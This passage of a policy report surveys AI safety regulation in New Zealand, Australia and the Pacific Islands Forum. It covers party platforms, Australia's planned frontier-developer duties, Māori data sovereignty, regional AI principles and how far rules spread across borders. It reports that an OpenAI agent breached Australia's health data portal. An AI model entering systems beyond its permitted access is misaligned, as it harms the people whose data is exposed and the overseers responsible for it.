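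Local harms are one reason to write local rules, but many of the harms Labour lists happen everywhere. Scams and sexual deepfakes (fake images of real people) look much the same in Auckland and Brisbane, and a parliament could copy a good law against them. Labour's better examples concern the New Zealand state. Labour points out that the government has changed the law to let the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, use automated decision-making. New Zealand has to write its own rule on when an official must review a refused benefit, because no foreign regulator will.

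Another reason for a country to write its own rules is consent. New Zealanders can vote out a government that writes a bad rule, but they have no vote in Canberra or Brussels. If Parliament copies a foreign rule into law, this objection is partly answered, because members can debate and amend the rule and repeal it later. The objection remains when companies apply a foreign standard without any vote in New Zealand.

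Andrew Lensen, who co-wrote the open letter, said in The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where’s all the AI policy?* that New Zealand's trading partners all have some form of AI regulation, and that a country without any looks out of touch. This is a reason to have rules, but copying another country's would be enough. A better reason to lead is that New Zealand has sometimes moved ahead of larger countries, as with its nuclear-free law and the Christchurch Call against terrorist content online.

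Cost is a difficulty for Labour too. The party says it would set up the Office of AI with existing resources, but its technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, could not put a price on the plan, according to FutureFive's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026).

### How far apart the parties are

The two sides differ less in practice than their slogans suggest. Labour wants New Zealand to set its own rules, but it also promises to align standards with Australia where that helps, and to work on safety with Pacific countries, which have their own AI principles. Its leader, Chris Hipkins, made no apology for the plan's resemblance to Australia's, and said that alignment would help creators and businesses that work on both sides of the Tasman Sea. Such alignment is still a way of following foreign rules, though Labour would have a minister and an office to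 do it.

The parties that prefer to follow foreign rules have also proposed new domestic ones. National, the largest party in the outgoing government, wants to copy Australia's social media ban for under-16s. Laura McClure of ACT wrote a bill against harmful deepfakes, which passed its first reading in May 2026. The bill lapsed with the old Parliament, so the new one would have to revive it.

Their disagreement is mostly about institutions. National's spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, opposed a separate AI office or safety agency and warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios", according to News Wire. Seymour said that New Zealand already had an online safety regulator, Netsafe. But Netsafe is an independent charity that handles complaints, and only a court can order someone to remove harmful material. The Greens went furthest, proposing public registers of the AI systems that government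 agencies use, audits of high-risk algorithms, and an AI office that would grow into an independent commission.

Neither National nor Labour proposed requiring frontier developers to test their models or report incidents as a condition of doing business in New Zealand. Both would wait for others to act on this question, the most important one for AI safety.

New Zealand's election has not settled who will decide. The outgoing coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026). Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58, and Opportunity, a new centrist party, won seven. On 5 December a recount confirmed Labour's 189-vote win in Hamilton East. If National had won that seat, the coalition could have governed without Opportunity.

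By 6 December National was still negotiating with its two partners and Opportunity, and Christopher Luxon remained acting prime minister (The Straits Times, *New Zealand acting PM Luxon to be acting finance minister*). A group representing 94 tribal organisations had urged Labour to form a government with New Zealand First instead, but Hipkins said Labour still opposed such a deal (The Straits Times, *New Zealand centre-left parties urged to assess alternative path to power*). Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler*, thought a government unlikely before the new year. Until a new government forms, the caretaker government cannot make significant decisions on its own except in an emergency, so the 2025 strategy stands.

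### Australia's two changes of course

In September 2024 Australia's government issued a voluntary AI safety standard, as Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally-binding AI treaty* reported. The same day, the government proposed turning ten similar "guardrails" into law for high-risk uses of AI and for advanced general-purpose models. They included testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions made with AI.

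The mandatory guardrails never became law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, urged ministers to pause them until a review had identified gaps in existing law. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left them out. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, relied on existing tools such as enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act, criminal penalties for non-consensual deepfakes, and reviews of copyright and health law.

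The plan's main new body was an AI Safety Institute, due to open in early 2026. *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (Lundie, 2025) reported that the institute would work alongside existing regulators, and would probably test advanced systems and share findings with its counterparts abroad. At this point Australia's approach looked much like New Zealand's, except that Australia was paying for people who could test a model.

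Australian ministers moved towards legislation again in July 2026. *AI in Australia's interests*, published by the Prime Minister, announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, an office of that name opened in the department on 15 July to design the standards and put them into law. The first subjects were the energy and water that large data centres use and the protection of Australian creators, and safety from frontier models came later.

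Albanese signed the Call for Control in September and, at about the same time, urged the United States and China to agree on a pact like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*. That month OpenAI also told his government that its agent had breached the health data portal on 18 June. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reported that Albanese complained to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the three-month delay. OpenAI apologised.

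On 10 November the government said it would legislate duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists them:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
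- maintain and publish a safety framework
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The government has not yet said when the rules would start, which models they would cover or how large the penalties would be.

The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the OpenAI breach. One was to consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In the same report, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough people able to test models. Two weeks later Australia and Singapore agreed to share what they know about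 evaluating and certifying models, according to ABC Color's *Australia y Singapur acuerdan cooperar en IA y ciberseguridad ante amenazas digitales* (2026).

If New Zealand had copied Australia at every step, it would have drafted mandatory guardrails in 2024, dropped them in 2025 and started again in 2026. Supporters of waiting can fairly say that New Zealand avoided this work. But waiting relies on accidents happening in other countries first. Australia's last change followed a breach of its own systems, and the agent involved could as easily have entered a portal in Wellington.

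The breach also shows that New Zealand sometimes has to act itself to benefit from Australian rules. New Zealanders would benefit automatically from an Australian law that made developers build safer models, because they use the same models. But if Australian law makes OpenAI report an incident within a few days, the report goes to the Australian government. To receive such reports, New Zealand would have to pass its own law or arrange for Australia to share them.

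### Māori data sovereignty

New Zealand cannot copy a complete set of AI rules from abroad, because no foreign rules cover its obligations to Māori, the country's indigenous people. Data sovereignty is the claim of a state or a people to govern data about them. Te Mana Raraunga, a network of Māori researchers and data specialists, holds that Māori should govern Māori data, which it defines as any information from or about Māori people, their language, culture, resources or environments.

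The claim rests on the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and Māori leaders signed in 1840. The Māori text guarantees *tino rangatiratanga* (full authority) over lands, villages and *taonga* (treasured things). Supporters argue that language and inherited knowledge are taonga, and that authority over them therefore extends to digital copies.

Ordinary data law protects individuals. Suppose an AI developer collects old recordings of elders, now dead, reciting their tribe's genealogy. New Zealand's Privacy Act mostly protects living, identifiable people, and the copyright may have expired or belong to a broadcaster. The tribe therefore has little legal power over what the developer does, although the knowledge concerns all its members. Māori data sovereignty would give the tribe a say.

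Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north, has shown how this can work. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading aloud, and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech-recognition software, and lets others use the data only under a licence that requires benefits to return to Māori. OpenAI later trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on more than a thousand hours of te reo audio, and Te Hiku Media criticised the company for doing so without Māori consent.

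A safety guideline that recognised Māori data sovereignty would differ from an ordinary one at each stage of a model's life:

| Stage | Ordinary guideline | Guideline with Māori data sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Get individuals' consent or another lawful basis | Also get agreement from the tribe or group responsible for shared knowledge, and record its conditions |
| Testing | The developer chooses the tests and checks whether results differ between groups | Māori help decide what counts as harm, such as invented genealogies, and keep control of the test material |
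| Release | Assess how people could misuse the model | Also check that release respects the conditions on the data, which may rule out publishing the model's weights |
| Incidents | Tell the regulator and the people affected | Also tell the group whose knowledge is involved |

The change at the testing stage matters most for safety. A developer in California can check whether a model answers a question about bomb-making in te reo Māori, but it probably cannot tell whether an answer about a tribe's burial site reveals something the tribe keeps private.

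Critics ask who speaks for Māori. A tribe (*iwi*) and a sub-tribe (*hapū*) may disagree, and many Māori live in cities far from their tribal area. A guideline would have to name the group responsible for each kind of data, as Te Hiku Media's licence does for its recordings, and provide a way to settle disputes. Withdrawal is harder because a tribe can ask a developer to delete recordings, but the developer has no reliable way to remove what a trained model has learned from them short of retraining it. Agreement therefore has to come before training, when the developer may not yet know what it will use the data for.

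Restricting data could also make models less safe for Māori speakers. A model trained on little te reo may have weaker safeguards in that language, as GPT-4 did in Zulu and Guarani. But Māori could keep control of their data and still allow some uses. Te Hiku Media collected its recordings so that Māori could have speech software, and a tribe could lend test material to a public evaluator without letting developers train on it.

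The 2025 strategy did not mention the Treaty, and Wilson (2025), in *New Zealand's AI strategy to drive economic growth*, reported concern about the omission. In its plan, Labour promises to work with iwi and hapū on how Māori data "is collected, owned, governed and used", but gives no detail. Trade law limits what either side could make compulsory. New Zealand belongs to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that restricts when members can require companies to store data locally. In 2021 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims that the Crown has broken the Treaty, found that the agreement's digital rules posed significant risks to Māori. A voluntary guideline could recommend local storage without conflicting with the agreement, but developers could ignore it.

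### Joint rules with Australia

New Zealand could also write rules with Australia, sharing the cost while keeping a vote. The two countries have done this for food but failed to do it for medicines.

Australia and New Zealand signed a treaty on food standards in 1995. An agency now called Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ) drafts rules on matters such as additives, allergens and labels. The full joint code took effect in December 2002. A meeting of ministers can accept a standard, reject it or ask for a review. The Australian federal government, the six states, the two main territories and New Zealand each have one vote, so New Zealand has one of the ten votes.

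New Zealand accepts being outvoted because it can opt out of a standard in exceptional circumstances, on grounds of health, safety, trade, environment or culture. Each country also enforces the code itself. The joint food system has survived two disagreements. In 2007 ministers decided that bakers should add folic acid to bread to prevent birth defects. Australia made this compulsory in 2009, but New Zealand delayed it until 2023 after a public outcry. In 2024 New Zealand opted out of a new joint standard for infant formula, one of its main exports.

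The plan for medicines was more ambitious. Under a treaty signed in December 2003, one agency would have replaced both countries' regulators and approved individual medicines, medical devices and natural health products for both markets. Australia already regulated natural health products as medicines, while New Zealand treated most of them as dietary supplements, and makers and users of these products opposed the change. In 2007 New Zealand's government shelved the bill to create the agency because it could not get a majority in Parliament. The two prime ministers revived the plan in 2011, but the two governments abandoned it in November 2014 after reviewing its costs and benefits.

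These cases suggest that New Zealand will more readily share responsibility for writing general standards than for deciding on individual products. A joint AI body like the one for food standards would write common testing methods and incident definitions. Each country would enforce them, and New Zealand could add its own provisions on Māori data. A joint body that licensed each AI model would be more like the medicines agency, and the New Zealand government would have to explain to voters why officials partly answerable to Australia had blocked a product that New Zealanders wanted.

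The comparison with food has limits. A food standard can last for decades, and the joint code took seven years from treaty to full effect, during which several generations of AI models would have been replaced. Australia would also gain little from sharing power over AI with a country less than a fifth of its size. An arrangement in force since 1998 lets most goods that are legal to sell in one country be sold in the other. It probably would not cover an AI model used over the internet, which looks more like a service.

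New Zealand has another precedent that needs no treaty. National and ACT agreed in 2023 that the country's medicines regulator should approve a drug within 30 days once two recognised foreign regulators had approved it, and their government introduced a bill to that effect in 2025. New Zealand could similarly accept an AI model's safety tests if two recognised institutes, such as Australia's and Britain's, had carried them out. This would define "fast follower" precisely by naming the leaders and setting a deadline. It would work only if those institutes published their results or at least shared them with New Zealand's government. Frontier developers have also so far decided much of what testers may see.

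The Australian bill, which ministers have announced but not published, may be New Zealand's most practical opening. In June the two prime ministers agreed on the importance of a close relationship on AI, including "targeted and proportionate" safety measures. While the bill is being drafted, a new government in Wellington could ask Canberra to share reports of incidents that affect New Zealanders and to let New Zealand officials work inside the AI Safety Institute. Both would cost much less than a regulator, and New Zealand could pursue them without first deciding whether to follow or lead.

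## The Pacific Island states' common position on AI

New Zealand can hope to borrow testers and get incident reports from Australia. The Pacific Island states have fewer officials and less to offer in return, so they have looked for a common position through the Pacific Islands Forum, whose 18 members include Australia and New Zealand. In July 2025 the Forum had no statement on AI, and no island country had published a national AI strategy, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Bridging the divide* (2025). In September 2026 the Forum's leaders endorsed a single set of AI principles for the region.

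### How the region reached a position

The Pacific states' work toward a common position began with telecommunications. A 2022 conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) convinced Pacific governments that they needed a united front on digital questions, according to *Pacific ICT Ministers endorse Lagatoi Declaration for an united front*, from the regional telecoms association PITA. In August 2023, Papua New Guinea (PNG) hosted the first meeting of the region's ministers for information and communications technology (ICT), who signed the Lagatoi Declaration. The PNG Government counted twelve signatory countries, including Australia and New Zealand, while the Marshall Islands, the Cook Islands and Tuvalu agreed to the text by video link.

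The declaration's priorities included infrastructure, cybersecurity and skills, but not AI. It mattered for AI mainly because the ministers kept meeting. By June 2026 PNG and Australia were promoting AI principles to the other Forum members. The aims included digital sovereignty, accountability and value for money, according to PNG's acting ICT minister, Peter Tsiamalili (PNG Government, 2026).

The ICT ministers adopted the principles in Port Moresby on 23 July, and the Forum's foreign ministers backed them in August. The leaders endorsed them as the Pacific Digital and Artificial Intelligence Technology Principles at their meeting in Koror, Palau, in early September.

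Australia was involved throughout. Australia, PNG and the United States convened the cyber week that led up to the ICT ministers' meeting, according to the Australian High Commission's *Digital Transformation Summit and Pacific Cyber Week kicks off in Port Moresby* (2026). As a Forum member, Australia was entitled to promote a text, but it also funds much of the region's digital work, which makes its proposals harder to refuse. Fiji's policing minister, Ioane Naivalurua, nevertheless described the principles as tailored to Pacific needs, according to FBC News' *Pacific AI principles endorsed* (2026).

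### What the leaders agreed

The leaders set out what they want from AI in the communiqué from Koror, as PINA's *Pacific Leaders set AI rules, push stronger digital connectivity* (2026) reported. They also agreed that the principles should guide a Pacific AI Governance Framework, which they will consider in 2027. Each of their points leaves something for that framework to settle:

| What the leaders want | What a framework would have to settle |
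|---|---|
| AI that is "human-centred, inclusive and aligned with Pacific values" | Who decides whether a system fits those values, and what happens if it does not |
| Technology that narrows inequalities | Whether to compare the islands with rich countries, or villages with towns |
| More Pacific capacity, skills and digital sovereignty | Which data must stay in the region, and who pays for the staff |
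| Protection of languages, cultures and traditional knowledge | Who may refuse on a community's behalf |
| Transparency, accountability, safety and meaningful human oversight | Which systems need a human check, and who answers for a system bought abroad |
| Action on the energy and environmental costs of digital technology | Whether the duty falls on island governments or on foreign data centres |

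These points mostly concern how Pacific governments choose, buy and use AI, which is where those governments have legal power. None of them puts a duty on companies that train frontier models. Safety is one of several aims, and it may mean only that the tools a ministry buys should work reliably.

### Turning principles into a framework

The foreign ministers wanted the principles "tested and adapted" before the leaders consider the framework, according to PINA's *Pacific Ministers back AI rules and safer digital spaces as connectivity expands* (2026). One way to do that is to apply them to AI that Pacific governments already use. In Kiribati, for example, AI-assisted satellite monitoring has helped the government recover about US$2 million a year in fines for illegal fishing, according to the UN Development Programme's *The Pacific's Stake in Shaping AI's Future* (2026).

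If the system flags a boat, human oversight would mean that a fisheries officer checks the evidence before anyone issues a fine. Transparency would mean that the owner learns software flagged the boat and can dispute the result. But publishing how the system picks its targets would help poachers avoid it, so the transparency rule needs an exception. For digital sovereignty, the drafters would have to decide whether a foreign supplier may keep the tracking data. Working through this one case would give them several clauses that the principles lack. Nauru (now officially Naoero) and Vanuatu use AI to help diagnose illness, where the main question would be whether a tool trained on patients elsewhere works on theirs.

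The framework also needs laws to support it. New Zealand's light-touch policy relies on existing privacy and consumer law, but Devpolicy Blog found that most Pacific Island countries have no comprehensive law on either. Copying New Zealand's approach would leave them with little to enforce. France could eventually extend the EU's AI Act to two other Forum members, its territories New Caledonia and French Polynesia, according to The Strategist's *Australia and the EU should work with the South Pacific on AI* (2025). A framework that suits all 18 members would therefore probably set minimum standards and let each government choose how to meet them.

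The AI Asia Pacific Institute, a regional research group, has proposed a technical assistance facility to help governments write strategies and modernise their laws. So far, Australia has given Standards Australia, its national standards body, about A$420,000 to write AI toolkits for Pacific governments, according to the Australian High Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkits for the Pacific* (2026). Split among fourteen island countries, that is about A$30,000 each, which might pay for good guidance but not for a specialist to apply it.

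New Zealand will chair the Forum and host its leaders in 2027. As chair, it can press officials to finish a draft and offer its own agencies to test it, but it cannot impose one because the Forum normally decides by consensus. New Zealand would also be asking others to agree on protecting traditional knowledge even though its own AI strategy did not mention the Treaty of Waitangi.

Critics doubt that the Forum will deliver much. Devpolicy Blog's report on the Koror summit called the communiqué "increasingly flabby". The communiqué's 76 paragraphs contain "reaffirmed" 38 times, "endorsed" 20 times and "tasked" once. Counting verbs is a crude test, and it is normal to endorse principles a year before a framework. But several of the leaders who have to find the money were absent. The leaders of Fiji, Kiribati, New Caledonia, Samoa and Vanuatu did not attend, and the prime minister of Solomon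 Islands flew home to face a no-confidence motion.

Before the principles existed, East Asia Forum's *Pacific island nations must reboot regional AI leadership* argued that regional work on AI was ad hoc and that the islands risked becoming passive consumers of foreign systems. It called for stronger regional bodies for digital technology. The islands now have shared principles, but they still need an institution with the staff to act on them.

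### Knowledge, languages and energy

The Pacific's most distinctive contribution concerns knowledge that nobody has turned into data. UNDP points out that much of what island communities know about navigation, weather, land and the ocean is oral and belongs to the group. Some of it is sacred and deliberately never written down. Most AI rules apply only once data exist, governing who may collect, copy or sell a record, so they do not help people who want no record at all.

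Māori data sovereignty would give a tribe a say over recordings of its elders. Pacific communities could go further and claim a right to refuse to be recorded.

That right would be hard to enforce, because a clan could not easily prove that a model had absorbed its knowledge without revealing the knowledge. A register could help by listing the subjects that are off limits and who speaks for them, without describing the content. Developers would then have to ask before using material on those subjects. Not every community would want this. Tuvalu, which may lose much of its land to the sea, is using digital technology to preserve its culture, and leaving knowledge unrecorded is also a risk for its people.

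Other developing regions also raise the question of languages, but the problem is extreme in the Pacific, where PNG alone has more than 800. Tonga is building AI tools that let people deal with the government in their own language. These will be safe only if the underlying models refuse harmful requests in Tongan as reliably as in English, and GPT-4's failures in Zulu and Guarani show why this needs testing. Developers are unlikely to hire testers for 800 languages, but Forum members could start by writing tests for widely spoken ones, such as Tok Pisin, Fijian and Samoan, and offer the tests to every developer.

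AI's energy use burdens the islands in two ways. Data centres elsewhere add to the emissions that raise sea levels. This makes energy use a matter of survival for Tuvalu but not for Australia, although Australia's planned AI standards also start with data centres. Many islands also generate their own electricity from imported diesel, and the leaders in Koror approved terms for a Renewable Energy Commissioner to help reduce that dependence. Digital sovereignty seems to require keeping data in the country, which means running servers there. On a small island, those servers may compete with homes and clinics for expensive power.

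### What Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Tonga can do

Fiji has made AI a pillar of its development plan for 2024 to 2029 and has launched a national AI hub. East Asia Forum regards it as the emerging regional leader but notes that much of the work depends on outsiders. The accounting firm KPMG runs a centre in Suva with a promised 40 jobs, the Chinese city of Guangzhou gave a school an AI laboratory, and a British company supplied an app for insurance claims after disasters. Fiji also has diplomatic experience. One of its officials chairs the Pacific's forum on telecoms policy and regulation, according to FBC News' *Fiji chairs Pacific digital policy forum*. FBC News also reported that its prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, has asked the UN Security Council for an intergovernmental process to design safeguards for AI in global security.

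PNG has done more than any other island state to create the common position. Its ICT department also plans a national approach to AI based on data sovereignty, public digital infrastructure and new legislation, according to Digital Watch's *Papua New Guinea plans AI framework centred on data sovereignty and legislation*. In March 2026 Telikom PNG and Datec PNG, working with the cloud firm CloudSigma, launched what the government calls its first sovereign AI data centre. A minister, William Duma, said at the launch, "This is about sovereignty," according to PNG Haus Bung. Storing data in PNG makes it harder for foreign courts or companies to access, but gives the country no control over how foreign developers train the models that process it.

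Tonga, with about 100,000 people, has concentrated on public services. It has assessed its digital readiness, started commercial 5G and begun rebuilding government services around digital access. This gives its officials practical experience of using AI that a larger country with a strategy but few working systems may lack. In *AI and DPI as the Pacific's wayfinding to inclusive growth*, Gupta complains that the region accumulates pilot projects that rarely spread between countries, and proposes shared foundations that each government could adapt.

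None of these projects involves testing frontier models, which is probably sensible because a dozen island governments could not each staff a laboratory and would gain more from access to Australia's. Even separate AI strategies may be too much. Amanda Watson, commenting on Devpolicy Blog's 2025 article, asked why countries could not add AI to their existing digital strategies. The AI Asia Pacific Institute replied that AI changes so fast that governments need a document they can update often. Watson's suggestion looks easier for a ministry with two people working on digital policy.

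### Voting together at the UN

Researchers on a 2024–25 fellowship run by the Australian group Good Ancestors proposed that Pacific Island nations form a voting bloc on AI safety at the UN. *AI Governance Summer Fellowship*, which summarises the proposal, cites these nations' record on climate change as the model. Twelve of the UN's 193 members are Pacific Island countries (Hasenkamp 2025, *Pacific priorities at the UN General Assembly’s 2025 General Debate*). The Cook Islands and Niue belong to the Pacific Islands Forum but not to the UN. The twelve have roughly 13 million people, about four-fifths of them in Papua New Guinea, so they hold 6 percent of the votes with less than 0.2 percent of the world's population.

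The Pacific Island states' twelve votes would seldom decide a General Assembly resolution on AI. The Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, so if twelve supporters had switched sides, the result would still have been 105 to 14. Twelve votes carry more weight when a resolution needs two-thirds of the votes cast, because each vote against offsets two in favour, but the Assembly applies that rule only to budgets and other matters it considers important.

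A bloc could help the islands more by saving staff time than by winning votes. In SafeGround's *Mobilising Pacific Voices on Autonomous Weapons at the UN General Assembly*, Jeanne Wills, who lobbied Pacific delegates on autonomous weapons, explained that they rarely attend the Assembly's disarmament committee because each covers several committees at once. If one delegate speaks for twelve countries, the other eleven can attend other meetings. The islands already speak for one another in this way. A UN transcript of one debate records Tuvalu endorsing statements that Palau, Solomon Islands and Fiji had each made for a different group of island states.

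The Pacific Island states agree on some security questions. Wills found no Pacific representative who disputed the need for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and Kiribati co-sponsored a resolution on the subject. The resolution is weak evidence of agreement among the islands, though, because it passed by 161 to 3. They divide on other matters, such as a 2025 resolution about a two-state solution for Israel and the Palestinians, on which Fiji abstained while Solomon Islands and the Marshall Islands voted in favour (RNZ, 2025).

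The best recent test of the Pacific Island states' unity came in July 2026, when a Chinese submarine launched an intercontinental ballistic missile that crossed the maritime zones of several Forum members and landed near the boundary between Kiribati and Tuvalu. Many of the governments concerned had little or no warning. When the foreign ministers met in August, Kiribati and Nauru refused to sign a critical statement, according to Mayger in *Pacific leaders criticise China's new missile test, call for advance notice*. Kiribati's leader argued that singling out China was unfair when the United States tests missiles from the Marshall Islands. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, replied that the Americans give proper notice and have the Marshall Islands' agreement.

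The leaders in Koror tried neutral wording that "registered concern" and called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of missile tests, without naming China. Nauru, which switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing in 2024, still dissociated itself in a footnote. Kiribati had no representative in the room when the leaders settled the text, according to AP's *Pacific leaders at summit fail to reach unanimous condemnation*. Australia's energy minister, Chris Bowen, said afterwards that the region did not need unanimity to express a strong view, according to The Straits Times' *Pacific summit backs concerns over China missile test despite Nauru dissent*. That is a fair point about a UN bloc, which could still cast ten votes, but it is less true of the Forum, where a statement carries weight partly because every member has agreed to it.

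At the same meeting nobody recorded any dissent from the AI principles, which place no obligations on China or the United States. A useful AI safety rule would place obligations on both. One example is a duty to warn other countries when a developer loses control of a model, similar to the notice that the leaders wanted for missiles. If an incident involved a Chinese developer, Nauru and Kiribati might object again. If it involved an American developer, Palau, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia might have doubts, because they rely on the United States for their defence and much of their public funding. The Forum would have a better chance of agreement if it wrote such a duty into the 2027 framework before an incident gave any member a reason to protect a larger partner.

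## What a country with no frontier developer can require

The Pacific framework due in 2027 can make frontier models safer only if governments that host no frontier developer can win concessions from companies abroad. Advocates of coalitions think such governments can have real power over developers, while Leicht wants them to concentrate on how people use AI.

### What twenty governments have written so far

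The most complete record of what these governments have tried is the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers nineteen places, from Peru to Taiwan, plus the EU. Five researchers read the official texts of laws, bills, guidance and strategies published by 30 July 2026. They split each document into individual provisions, because a long AI strategy may impose no obligations. They kept only provisions aimed at general-purpose AI or at dangers specific to it, and left out military uses. When a full search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

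The researchers sorted 382 provisions from 101 documents into four areas, which follow a model from before its release to after an accident:

1. Systemic risk assessment: who has to look for harms that could spread through a whole sector or society.
2. Evaluation and verification: who has to test a model, or check what its developer claims about it.
3. Prohibitions and monitoring: what nobody may do, and who watches for breaches.
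4. Serious incident reporting: who has to tell whom after something has gone badly wrong.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, though this counts EU law for Germany and a Chilean bill that has not passed. The study's conclusion gives the number as fifteen. Binding law contains 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

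Evaluation has the smallest share of binding rules. Only six of the 136 provisions on it are in binding law, and 90 provide for companies or agencies to assess themselves. The study's summary reports no binding evaluation duty on model developers outside the EU, but the detailed results list one exception, an article in South Korea's 2025 AI law. Elsewhere, binding rules on AI apply mainly to those who use or distribute it, such as Brazilian courts and Australian internet services.

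Governments also forbid uses far more often than abilities. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 concern a use and 24 an ability. A regulator can test for an ability before release, but can punish a use only after somebody has tried it. Fifty-six percent of the prohibitions include no method for detecting a breach.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments have already turned towards AI's users, as Leicht recommends. That does not show he is right about their power, because the study covers what governments have written, not what they tried and failed to enforce. Australia's plan for binding duties on frontier developers came more than three months after the study's cut-off date. The study's scoring criteria also draw on the EU's AI Act, which partly explains why the EU scores best. The sample includes neither New Zealand nor any Pacific Island state.

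A rule's legal form can also be a poor guide to its effect. Japan has no binding law in any of the four areas, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

### Testers without powers

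Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or something similar. Only the EU's, the European AI Office, can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate. It tests the models that companies choose to submit and can publish a worrying result, but it cannot make the company change anything. Independent evaluators have also told researchers that developers give them inconsistent access, for days rather than weeks.

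Schwab and colleagues argue that a country can close this gap by itself, without waiting for the world to agree on which abilities to ban. Its parliament could specify what must happen when an institute reports a dangerous result. For example, the developer might have thirty days to answer, after which a regulator could suspend the model from public services.

Other unfinished rules can be fixed the same way. In 2023, Dubai's international financial centre adopted data-protection rules that allowed some commercial uses of AI only under certain conditions. In 2026 it added a certification scheme to check that those conditions are met. A country that bans AI-generated abuse images but has nobody looking for breaches could likewise appoint a monitor.

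Legal changes like these help most in regulating how people use AI. A statute can give an institute power over a model sold in the country, but it cannot make a developer in California hand over an unreleased one. To get that access, the government must be able to withhold something the developer wants.

### Which duties spread abroad

A company that must follow a rule in one country can sell the compliant version everywhere or keep a second version for places without the rule. It will sell one version if keeping two would cost more than it saves. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the result the Brussels Effect, because companies have often found it cheapest to follow EU rules worldwide. The term also covers governments copying EU law.

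Whether an AI rule spreads in this way depends on what it asks the company to do:

| Duty | What a second version would take | Does it reach other countries? |
|---|---|---|
| Send a private report to a regulator | Nothing, since the company simply does not send it elsewhere | No |
| Publish a safety plan | Not possible, since anyone can read a public document | Yes, as information |
| Put a filter or age check around the model | A setting that depends on the user's country | Only if the company chooses |
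| Change how the model learns | More training and a second round of tests | Probably, if the company stays in the market |

At California's threshold, one training run costs about $200 million, so few developers would train a second model to avoid a modest safety rule. Later changes, such as teaching a finished model to refuse certain requests, can be cheaper to make separately for different markets. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) called the more expensive approach, in which versions diverge early in development, "early forking". They expected parts of the AI Act to spread beyond the EU, helped by its large market, strict rules, capable regulators and customers who would not go elsewhere.

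Schwab and colleagues relay a more sceptical argument. Companies met the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, by rebuilding the systems that store and handle data, which left them no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. An AI developer can offer the same model everywhere but vary the documents around it, giving European customers a full risk assessment and New Zealanders a short summary. Iradukunda (2025) argues, by contrast, that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so the developers that sign it will follow it worldwide.

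There is little evidence so far on either side. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* in The Brussels Times describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies that supporters can cite. Nearly half of the companies that mention the Act in their disclosures are based outside the EU, most often in the United States. But the Act already applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so a mention may show only that a company knows the law.

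*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) points the other way. It found that AI companies' privacy policies still use the GDPR's vocabulary, but that only the French developer Mistral refers to the AI Act. This evidence is also weak, because a privacy policy is an odd place to look for safety measures and the study appeared before the EU could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

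Few governments have copied the EU AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* cites Peru, which has two AI laws along European lines, and found only Canada and Brazil drafting something similar. Schwab and colleagues found that some governments had borrowed the Act's category of "high-risk" AI uses, but none had adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. South Korea wrote its own version with a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, so a model between the two thresholds faces the heavier duties only in Europe. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) contrasts the Brussels Effect with a view of the Act as one of several approaches that governments can learn from.

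Safety reporting may still spread to other countries if companies can reuse their reports. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that Europe should make its reports so standard that a developer would rather send the same one to every regulator than write a separate one for each. On this view, small states benefit because sending them a copy takes almost no extra work, even though the law requiring the report has no force in their territory.

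### How large a market has to be

An illustrative case shows what market size can buy. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $20 a year for each resident of a country where it sells its model. It will accept a rule if that profit exceeds the rule's yearly cost, and otherwise leave. Take two rules, a duty to report incidents that costs $5 million a year and a change to the model that costs $1 billion a year. With Canada's population at about 41.5 million and the EU's at 450 million, the results are:

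| Market | Profit a year | $5 million reporting duty | $1 billion model change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga | $2 million | Leaves | Leaves |
| New Zealand | $106 million | Complies | Leaves |
| New Zealand and Australia | About $660 million | Complies | Leaves |
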